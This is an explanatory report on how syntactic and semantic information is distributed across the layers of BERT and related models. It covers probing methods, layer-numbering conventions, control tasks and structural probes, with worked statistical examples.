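# Where syntax, word order and word meaning sit across the layers of a language model

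## Layers, word vectors and the question of where information sits

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that works on lists of numbers called vectors. A transformer turns each token of a sentence (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, then revises these vectors in a series of steps called layers. Researchers call a token's vector after a given layer its hidden state at that layer.

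Researchers can often recover a good deal of linguistic information from hidden states, such as whether a word is a noun or which of its senses the writer meant, although nobody designed these states to be readable. Some layers make this easier than others. At which layer is each kind of information easiest to recover?

Much of the evidence comes from one model, BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers. 30% of the results in those articles concern BERT itself, and 58% concern BERT or one of its variants.

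### A word's path through BERT

The base version of BERT, described by Devlin, Chang and colleagues in *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. A common word, such as "play" in "They saw a play on Broadway", is a single piece. A rarer word such as "madhouse" may split in two, and researchers who want one vector for the whole word usually average the vectors of its pieces.

For each piece, BERT looks up a vector of 768 numbers. It adds a second vector that marks the piece's position in the text and a third that marks whether the piece belongs to the first or the second of two sentences. The sum is the input embedding. The input embedding for "play" contains nothing about "saw" or "Broadway", and it would be the same in any other sentence with "play" in fourth place. The layers have no other information about word order, so without the position vector the hidden state of "dog"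 would be the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

The input embeddings then pass through twelve layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, calculates how much each token in the sentence should count for "play" and mixes in information from each in that proportion. The second part is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector, which is partly why neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. Each layer outputs a list of 768 numbers for "play", which gives the token thirteen vectors in total, one input embedding and twelve hidden states. (BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.) A vector's position relative to other vectors is what matters, since any one of its numbers usually means nothing by itself.

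Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of them with a mask marker, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the final hidden states. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. They didn't give it a grammar or a dictionary, so any specialisation among the layers is a by-product of this training, and another model may specialise differently.

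BERT is a masked model, which learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 are generative models, which learn to predict the next token from the text before it. The two kinds of model can have almost the same architecture. Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and the main difference between the two networks is that a token in GPT can attend only to tokens on its left.

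That restriction greatly affects what a hidden state can hold. In BERT, the vectors for "play" in "They saw a play on Broadway" and "They saw a play at second base" can differ from the first layer on. In a generative model, they're identical at every layer because the words that distinguish the two senses come later. The last layer also serves a different purpose in the two kinds of model. BERT's last hidden state for "play" is used to identify the word in that position, while a generative model's is used to predict the word after it.

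### Words in a sentence and words in general

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give every word one fixed, or static, vector, based on the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, points out that the animal "bear" and the verb "bear" therefore share one vector, which ends up somewhere between the two meanings. Hidden states are contextual vectors, so each occurrence of a word gets its own vector.

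Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, compared GloVe and contextual vectors for the word "play". Its nearest neighbours in GloVe are a mix of "playing", "game", "players" and "football". With contextual vectors, "play" in a sentence about baseball was near another sporting "play", and "play" in a sentence about Broadway was near another theatrical one.

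Models produce a vector for each word token, which is one occurrence of a word in a sentence. But people who rate how alike "cup" and "mug" are see the words without context, so their ratings apply to word types, or words in general. To compare the vectors with these ratings, researchers have to reduce a word's many token vectors to a representation of its type. The simplest way is to average them into one vector, called a single-prototype embedding. Another is to keep several vectors per word, one for each cluster of uses.

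### Syntax, word order, similarity and relatedness

Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences. Noam Chomsky's sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. Reversing the order of its five words makes it ungrammatical as well.

Word order is the sequence of words in a sentence. In English it is a strong clue to syntax, but the two are different. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compare "I ate the mango with a spoon" with "I liked the twist in the plot". The parts of speech come in the same order, but "with a spoon" modifies "ate" while "in the plot" modifies "the twist". A model could therefore encode the position of every word without encoding which words modify which.

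For word meaning, the important distinction is between similarity and relatedness. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) illustrates it with cars, bikes and petrol. Cars and bikes are similar because both have wheels and are means of transport. Cars and petrol are not alike, but they are related because they turn up together in life and in text. People easily confuse similarity with relatedness. In WordSim-353, an older, widely used set of human ratings that was often cited as a test of similarity, "coffee" and "cup" score higher than "car" and "train".

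Linguists draw a roughly parallel distinction between paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations. Words are in a paradigmatic relation if they can replace each other in the same slot, and in a syntagmatic relation if they tend to occur together. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, give "rug" and "carpet" as a paradigmatic pair (the bug can be on either) and "car" and "gasoline" as a syntagmatic pair (one fills the car with gasoline). Paradigmatic relations don't match similarity perfectly, since "easy" and "difficult" both fit in "The test was very ..." but have opposite meanings.

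### Cosine and rank correlation

The usual measure of how close two vectors lie is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors **u** and **v**, multiply them number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Suppose that vectors had two numbers instead of 768, with "car" at (3, 4), "bike" at (4, 3) and "petrol" at (5, 0). All three have length 5. The cosine of "car" and "bike" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and that of "car" and "petrol" is (15 + 0) / 25 = 0.60. Cosine depends on the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

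To check a layer against human judgment, researchers take a list of word pairs, compute a cosine for each pair, and see whether the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the human ratings do. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures this. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then, provided there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with similarity ratings out of ten:

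| Word pair | Human rating | Cosine | Human rank | Cosine rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 9 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car, bike | 7 | 0.96 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| car, petrol | 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| coffee, cup | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Because ρ depends only on the order, a layer whose cosines all fall between 0.90 and 0.99 can score as high as one whose cosines spread from 0 to 1.

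Hill and colleagues used the same statistic to measure how much similarity and relatedness overlap. They estimated similarity from distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, and association from an experiment in which people gave the first word that came to mind. The two estimates correlated at 0.65 across the associated pairs. A layer that ranks word pairs well by similarity will therefore usually rank them passably by relatedness too, so if the two peak at different depths, the difference is one of degree.

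### Present, easy to extract, or used

A good score at some layer can support three claims, and it's easy to move from one to the next without noticing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of training small classifiers on hidden states, traces how early studies did this.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. For a sentence as a whole, this is close to trivial. The input embeddings already contain every word and its position, and each layer computes its output from the output of the layer below, so no layer can hold information about the sentence that the input lacked. A classifier of unlimited power would measure only how much information is present, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains is called mutual information, so it could never do better at a higher layer than at the input. A single token's vector, however, can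 gain information at higher layers because attention brings it in from other tokens, as when the vector for "play" gains information about "Broadway".

A more interesting claim is that the information is easy to extract. A telephone directory sorted by name lists who has each number, but looking up the owner of a given number is hard. Sorting the directory by number makes this easy without adding any information. When a very simple classifier succeeds at layer 6 and fails at layer 1, the layers in between have done something like that sorting.

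The strongest claim is that the model uses the information at that layer. Neither a classifier's score nor a correlation with human ratings can establish this, because, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, later layers may never use a property that a researcher has decoded. Testing for use means changing the hidden states and measuring how the model's predictions change. Belinkov describes one experiment in which shifting the hidden states towards the correct grammatical number improved a model's verb agreement, and another in which removing properties that classifiers could read very well did not necessarily hurt the model's word predictions much. Such tests are still uncommon, making up 19% of the work on syntax according to Graichen and colleagues. When a study reports that a property "is in" a layer, it is safest to read this as a claim about how easily the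 property can be extracted there.

### How researchers number the layers

A test's peak layer is the layer that scores best on it, but papers number layers differently. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) counts the input embeddings as layer 0 and BERT-base's own layers as 1 to 12. Other papers also count from 1 to 12 but give the embeddings no number. Chronis and Erk number the twelve layers from 0 to 11, so their layer 7 is Tenney and colleagues' layer 8, and their layer 11 is the last layer.

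An error of one layer can matter because some of the disputed differences between peaks are only one or two layers wide. Verbal labels can also mislead, since authors draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places, as Graichen and colleagues noticed. Models also differ in depth, but when Tenney and colleagues compared BERT-base with BERT-large, they found that information tended to concentrate at about the same relative height in both. From here on, this report gives each result with the layer number used in the original paper and the layer's place in the stack, as in "layer 7, the eighth of twelve".

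### The common summary and its forerunner

Much of the literature finds that the form of a sentence is best read from BERT's lower and middle layers, and its meaning from the higher layers. Within word meaning, it also finds that similarity is best read from the upper middle of the stack and relatedness from the very end.

The first sentence draws mostly on Tenney and colleagues and the second on Chronis and Erk. But the idea predates BERT and goes back to ELMo, which Peters and colleagues introduced in early 2018. ELMo uses two layers of LSTMs rather than a transformer. LSTMs are networks that read a text one word at a time, and ELMo runs one set forwards and another backwards. The team trained a simple classifier to name parts of speech, and it got 97.3% right from the first layer and 96.8% from the second. For word senses, they matched each word to the nearest average vector for a known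 sense, which scored 67.4 with the first layer and 69.0 with the second. These results fit the pattern neatly, but the differences are small, and always guessing a word's first listed sense already scored 65.9.

In a broader follow-up, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, the same team (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) tested a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked at the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network. Accuracy on phrase structure peaked at the same layer or higher, and matching pronouns to the nouns they stand for worked best near the top. The agreement between three such different designs is probably the best early evidence that the ordering isn't specific to one architecture.

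Their claim about the input embeddings is weaker. They concluded that these vectors hold word form and very little meaning, because they did well on analogies like bird–birds and badly on ones like Athens–Greece. But the transformer's embeddings solved 48.8% of the Athens–Greece analogies, against 11.5% for the LSTM's. All of these models also built their input vectors from letters, which favours spelling, whereas BERT looks up a vector for each word piece.

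More recent work broadly supports this picture, but with less distinct boundaries between layers. Graichen and colleagues could identify the layers where classifiers detected syntax best in 56 studies, and these were most commonly the middle layers rather than the early ones. Acevedo and colleagues describe syntax first and semantics second as an "emergent consensus", but they could only partly confirm it for DeepSeek-V3, a generative model with 671 billion parameters. Sentence meaning was clearest in the model's central layers, while syntax was easy to detect across a much wider range of layers.

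## Classifiers trained on one layer at a time

Most of the evidence for the common summary comes from probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic label from a hidden state. To probe BERT-base for parts of speech, researchers run several thousand sentences through the model and save each word's hidden state at each layer. They then train twelve classifiers, one per layer, to predict the labels that human annotators gave the words, while leaving BERT unchanged. They test the classifiers on new sentences, and the layer whose classifier gets the most words right is the peak layer for parts of speech.

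The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state **h** by a grid of weights A and adds a constant for each label:

scores = A**h** + **b**

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. For 45 parts of speech and vectors of 768 numbers, A contains 34,560 weights. Many researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also respond to combinations of features. An MLP may find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also learn more of the labeling task itself instead of relying on what the vectors already encode.

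### Ten tasks on BERT-base

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, concluded that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They trained probes for ten existing tasks, each of which involves predicting a property of a whole sentence. BERT doesn't produce a separate vector for a sentence, so they used the hidden state of a marker that BERT adds to the start of every text. They number the layers from 1 to 12.

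| Task | What the probe has to tell | Their label | Peak layer | Accuracy at peak (%) | Accuracy at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | How long the sentence is | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Word content | Which word from a list it contains | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | How many levels its syntactic tree has | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top constituents | Which phrases stand at the top of the tree | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
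| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | The tense of the main verb | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | Whether the subject is singular or plural | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Object number | Whether the object is singular or plural | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Odd man out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
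| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

The two surface tasks differ clearly from the others. Training even makes sentence length harder to recover. At layer 12, a classifier predicts it with about 91% accuracy from a copy of BERT with random weights, but with only 69.5% accuracy from the trained model. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that more complex information displaces information about length.

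Many of the other peaks are only slightly higher than the layers around them. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so the position of its maximum means very little. Some peaks also move after subtracting the score of the random-weight copy, which removes what a probe can achieve without BERT's training. Subject number then peaks at layer 9 instead of 6, and top constituents at layers 9 and 10 instead of 7.

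The results also depend on which tokens' vectors are tested. The marker's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so any information in its hidden states about the other words must have arrived through attention. That probably explains why accuracy on word content is only 24.9% at layer 1. In another test in the same paper, Jawahar and colleagues used the words' own vectors. They represented 3,000 phrases, and 500 word sequences that weren't phrases, by the hidden states of their first and last tokens. They then sorted these into ten clusters and compared the clusters with phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 8. Phrase structure is therefore clearest at layer 1 or layer 7, depending on the test.

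Jawahar and colleagues also tested agreement between subject and verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet". They masked the verb and trained probes to predict whether it was singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy peaked at 95.7% at layer 8. With four misleading nouns, it was 20% at layer 1, possibly because the probe relied on the wrong noun, and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. They conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance relations. But the peak moved by only one layer, and 48.9% is about chance.

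A last experiment approximated BERT's vectors using the words of a sentence plus a code for each word's position. From layer 5 up, a code for the word's position in a syntactic tree gave the closest match. In the first four layers, counting words from the end of the sentence worked better. This is some of the paper's better evidence that syntax becomes prominent towards the middle layers.

### Eight tasks on BERT-large

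Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks and a more elaborate probe. The tasks were to label:

- parts of speech
- phrases
- dependencies (which word depends on which)
- named entities, such as people and organisations
- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
- coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing)
- finer properties of semantic roles
- relations between pairs of nouns

The probe receives only the vectors of the words in question. To label the role of "Pierre Vinken" in "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", it gets the vectors for the name and for "join". It can use information from the rest of the sentence only if those vectors already contain it.

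A property may span several layers, so the probe works on a mixture of them:

**h** = γ Σ s(ℓ) **h**(ℓ)

Here **h**(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, and layer 0 is the input embedding. The mixing weights s(ℓ), which are positive and add up to 1, and the scaling factor γ are learned as the probe is trained. Tenney and colleagues call the weighted average of the layer numbers, Σ ℓ s(ℓ), the centre of gravity.

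They also added layers one at a time. One probe gets layer 0 alone, the next gets layers 0 and 1, and so on up to layer 24. The difference score Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here is an invented example with a three-layer model and two tasks:

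| Layers available to the probe | Score on task A | Δ | Score on task B | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | | 60 | |
| 0 to 1 | 84 | 24 | 70 | 10 |
| 0 to 2 | 87 | 3 | 80 | 10 |
| 0 to 3 | 90 | 3 | 90 | 10 |

For task A, the expected layer is (1 × 24 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3) / 30 = 1.3. For task B, it is (1 × 10 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 10) / 30 = 2.0. Task B has the higher expected layer even though layer 2 contributes no more to the task than layer 1 or layer 3.

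Traditional language-processing software often works as a pipeline, in which each stage passes its results to the next. Tenney and colleagues found that their tasks followed the usual pipeline order: parts of speech, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences could depart from this order, as in an example from their poster, "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The probe identified Toronto's role in the sentence by layer 2 or 3, but it first classified Toronto as a place and switched to an organisation (the team) only between layers 3 and 7.

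### How much of the pipeline survives

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reanalysed both studies and found the support for a pipeline inconclusive. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12, so all but one of the semantic peaks fall within the syntactic range.

To put a number on this, Niu and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which compares tasks two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs in the expected order, where the more semantic task peaks deeper, and D the number in the reverse order. P is the number of pairs whose tasks have different labels, and Q the number whose tasks have different peak layers. Then

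τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

Pairing each of the three syntactic tasks with each of the five semantic ones gives 15 pairs. The semantic task peaks deeper in eight of them and less deep in three, with four ties. Of all 28 pairs among the eight tasks, 23 have different peak layers. Kendall's τ between task type and peak layer is therefore (8 − 3) / √(15 × 23) = 0.269, a weak correlation. Including the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, raises τ to 0.596, so these two tasks account for much of the apparent order.

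The task labels are doubtful. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense, subject number and object number are arguably syntax or word form. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group would raise τ to 0.60 even without the surface tasks, but it would leave only two semantic tasks, which is very little evidence for a claim about meaning.

The evidence for Tenney and colleagues' order depends on the measure used. Expected layer correlates at 0.93 with a task's place in the pipeline, but centre of gravity correlates at only 0.32, which could easily arise by chance with eight tasks. Niu and colleagues also argue that expected layer is a poor measure of depth. Like task B in the example, a task can get a high number because its gains are spread across the layers. In BERT-large, perfectly even gains would give an expected layer of 12.5. The tasks late in the pipeline have the most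 even gains, and in six of the eight tasks the largest single gain comes from layer 1. Niu and colleagues argue that the data would look much the same if syntactic and semantic information ran in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information more evenly distributed.

The centre of gravity can also mislead, because vectors are longer at some layers than at others and a layer with a small weight can still contribute a lot to the mixture. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) show this problem with mixing weights in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. Using a different measure, they found linguistic information deeper in ELECTRA and earlier in XLNet than in BERT, so the order in BERT may not carry over even to similar models.

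Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, and ran it on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks. It learns how much weight to give each layer and each token within a layer, and these weights can differ from sentence to sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds, which set its starting parameters, and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. The correlation with the pipeline was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

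The layer with the most weight varied a great deal. In the bigram-shift task, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. BERT was identical in both runs, so the difference comes from the probe. The token with the most weight varied much less. GridLoc gave most weight to the verb for tense and to the subject noun for subject number, usually at every layer. For tree depth, however, the probe drew on prepositions mostly around layer 3 and on nouns around layer 7. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the same kind of information can be in different layers for different words. GridLoc also relies on weights, so the problem of vector length may affect it.

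The distance between words can also affect the expected layer. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated seven of Tenney and colleagues' tasks on BERT-base and reproduced the original findings. They then sorted the test examples by context length, the number of tokens a probe must take into account to answer. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and noun relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

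Differences in context length can reverse a comparison between tasks. At every context length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But if the dependency examples all have long contexts and the named entity examples all have short ones, dependencies come out higher. By varying the mix of lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Many of those mixes would be unusual in a real dataset. Still, some pairs of tasks also changed order when both had the same mix of lengths, depending on the mix. Part of the apparent progression from syntax to meaning may therefore reflect a shift from short to long contexts.

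*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a paper on newer models, still describes the three-level order as established for BERT and GPT-2. These checks support only a weaker claim, that surface information is easiest to read from BERT's lower layers and that gains on syntactic tasks are more concentrated in the lower layers than gains on semantic tasks. There is no good evidence of a boundary between syntactic and semantic layers.

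### Whether the probe reads the layer or learns the task

A high score may also reflect the probe's own learning. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" without using anything the model has computed about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word type a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

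They tried this on ELMo, the two-layer forerunner of BERT, and on a version of it with untrained layers:

| Hidden states | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task but memorised random labels almost perfectly. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of limiting such probes, did not help consistently.

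Probes for part of speech are slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2, and earlier researchers took this to mean that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. But the probes are 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so the identity of each word may be easier to read there, and the probe can use it as a shortcut. A half-point difference in accuracy is therefore poor evidence about which layer best represents a property. When Hewitt and Liang trained linear-style probes to predict which word each word depends on, however, the probes were far more accurate on layer 1 and also marginally more selective.

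*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for always giving a word the same label, when a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best strategy for a control task is pure memorising, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. Control tasks can also conflict with other tests of how much a probe learns by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that seemed to learn least on other tests scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared. The paper's explanation is that hidden states may contain the information the control task requires, so success on it need not come from the probe alone.

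One alternative is to measure how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the hidden states, which reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that this needs less tuning than searching for a selective probe. Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained control probes on labels randomised by position because a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning was a possible shortcut.

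### How much each layer adds

Accuracy at a layer reflects everything a probe can extract there, including what lower layers have passed up. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured how much each layer adds. They trained one probe on layer i − 1 and another on layers i and i − 1 together, and took the difference in accuracy:

gain(i) = Acc([**h**(i); **h**(i − 1)]) − Acc(**h**(i − 1))

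Dividing a layer's gain by the sum of all positive gains gives its share of the total. (Layers with a negative gain count as zero.)

They applied this to seven BERT models, each for a different language, from English and Czech to Hebrew and Turkish. One pair of tasks separated words with their usual part of speech from words with a less usual one, such as "walk" as a noun. Another pair asked which word a given word depends on (its parent), and which word the parent depends on (its grandparent). In both pairs, they expected the more difficult task to come later. These are the averages over the seven models, each of which has twelve layers:

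| Task | Peak layer by accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gains from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less usual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Both pairs come out in the expected order when measured by accuracy, but less usual parts of speech come first when measured by gain. A probe can often predict a word's usual part of speech from the word alone, but it needs context to predict an unusual one, and context first becomes available at layer 1.

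Accuracy is the more useful measure for someone who wants to read a property off a model. But the pipeline claim is about the stage at which BERT computes a property, and gain comes closer to measuring that. Most of the gain occurs in the first three layers. This measure assumes that information builds up steadily, and Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that it would be less meaningful if information could skip layers.

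The layer where accuracy peaked also varied widely between models. For less usual parts of speech, it was layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute this to the languages, because the models also had different training data and sometimes different training methods. A peak layer from a single BERT model is therefore a weak basis for generalising, even to other models with the same design.

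### Layer profiles without a trained probe

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, tested each layer of BERT-base without training a probe. BERT normally predicts a masked word by passing the last layer's hidden state through an output layer. Aoyama and Schneider passed the hidden states of every layer through that same output layer. They masked the 55,590 tokens of a collection of English web reviews one at a time and checked whether each layer's top prediction was the original word or at least had the same part of speech.

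Accuracy on part of speech rose quickly in the lower layers and then levelled off, while accuracy on the exact word kept rising. Tenney and colleagues' formula gives an expected layer of 3.68 for part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. In "they fixed my ... doors", where the missing word was "garage", the top guesses at layer 3 included "own", "new" and "old", which fit after "my" but have little to do with doors. At layer 12, the top guesses included "car", "garage" and "apartment".

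This agrees with the idea that form comes before meaning, but the comparison favours that result because part of speech is bound to be easier to predict. A correct prediction of the word nearly always has the correct part of speech, and so do many wrong ones. The expected layer also varied widely with the kind of word. For the exact word, it was 3.11 for determiners such as "the", 7.53 for nouns and 8.05 for proper nouns. Even the part of speech of proper nouns had a later expected layer, at 6.68, than the exact word for determiners.

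Using BERT's own output layer removes the worry about what a probe has learned, but BERT's training fitted that layer only to the last hidden state. As Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge, a lower layer may score badly because its information is in a different format rather than missing.

### The wider literature

Graichen and colleagues compared 56 studies by layer and found that the middle layers most often gave the best results. In those studies, researchers usually described syntax as stronger in the middle layers, without claiming that other layers lacked it. Of 147 probing studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences may favour positive results.

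They also noticed that probes succeed about equally often on all kinds of syntax, although the models handle some kinds much better than others. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this mismatch on 32 open models and found that the syntactic features their probes extracted did not predict how well the models did on tests of English grammar. Probing has become less popular as researchers have grown more aware of such limits. The review includes 27 probing studies of masked models from 2022 and only 11 from 2023.

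The literature relies heavily on BERT and on English, which is the only language tested in 69% of the articles. Only 13% of the studies compare masked models with generative ones. The evidence that syntax is clearest in the middle layers therefore comes mainly from masked models of English.

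## Recovering sentence trees from each layer

Labels for single words and phrases capture only part of a sentence's syntax. Other researchers have tried to recover a sentence's whole structure from one layer, usually as a dependency tree.

A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on. Only the root, usually the main verb, has no head. In "The dog near us barked", the root is "barked", and "dog" depends on it as its subject. "The" and "near" depend on "dog", and "us" depends on "near". (Some annotation schemes attach "us" to "dog" and "near" to "us" instead.)

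The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Dog" and "barked" are three words apart in the sentence, but they are directly linked in the tree, so their distance is 1. "Us" and "barked" are neighbours in the sentence, but their distance is 3 because the path between them runs through "near" and "dog". Anyone who knows all the distances can redraw the tree by linking every pair of words at distance 1.

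Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains why a model trained only on text might learn such distances. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one with no food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away. A model that connects "was" with "chef" can better predict that the chef will stock up and return to the restaurant.

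### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the hidden states of ELMo and BERT. Their structural probe multiplies each word's hidden state by a grid of weights B and takes the squared distance between the results:

d_B(i, j)² = |B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)|²

Here **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the hidden states of words i and j at one layer. B is the only thing the probe learns, and it is the same for every sentence. Training looks for the B that brings the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances d_T, by minimising

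Σₛ (1 / |s|²) Σᵢⱼ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|

The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence s, which has |s| words. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the total.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones and left the reason open. The reason may be geometric. In the tree, "The", "near" and "barked" are each one link from "dog" and two links from each other. Two points that are 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from each other must lie on directly opposite sides of it. Three points can't all be opposite each other, so plain distances can't reproduce this tree. Squared distances can reproduce it if "dog" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "near" at (0, 1, 0, 0), "barked" at (0, 0, 1, 0) and "us" at (0, 1, 0, 1). Each link then has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras the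 squared distance between any two words is the number of links between them. For "us" and "barked", it is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

To turn predicted distances into a tree, the researchers compute a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. One method is to go through the pairs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless a path already connects the two words. The attachment score is the percentage of the true links that appear in this tree, ignoring their direction and type. (Its full name is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS.)

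A probe that linked every word to the next one would score 75% on "The dog near us barked" without any knowledge of syntax, because three of its four links would be right and only us–barked would be wrong. Hewitt and Manning therefore compared their results with four baselines, using newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection with annotated syntax. They also trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, from the squared length of its transformed vector. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root.

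| What the trees come from | Attachment score (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
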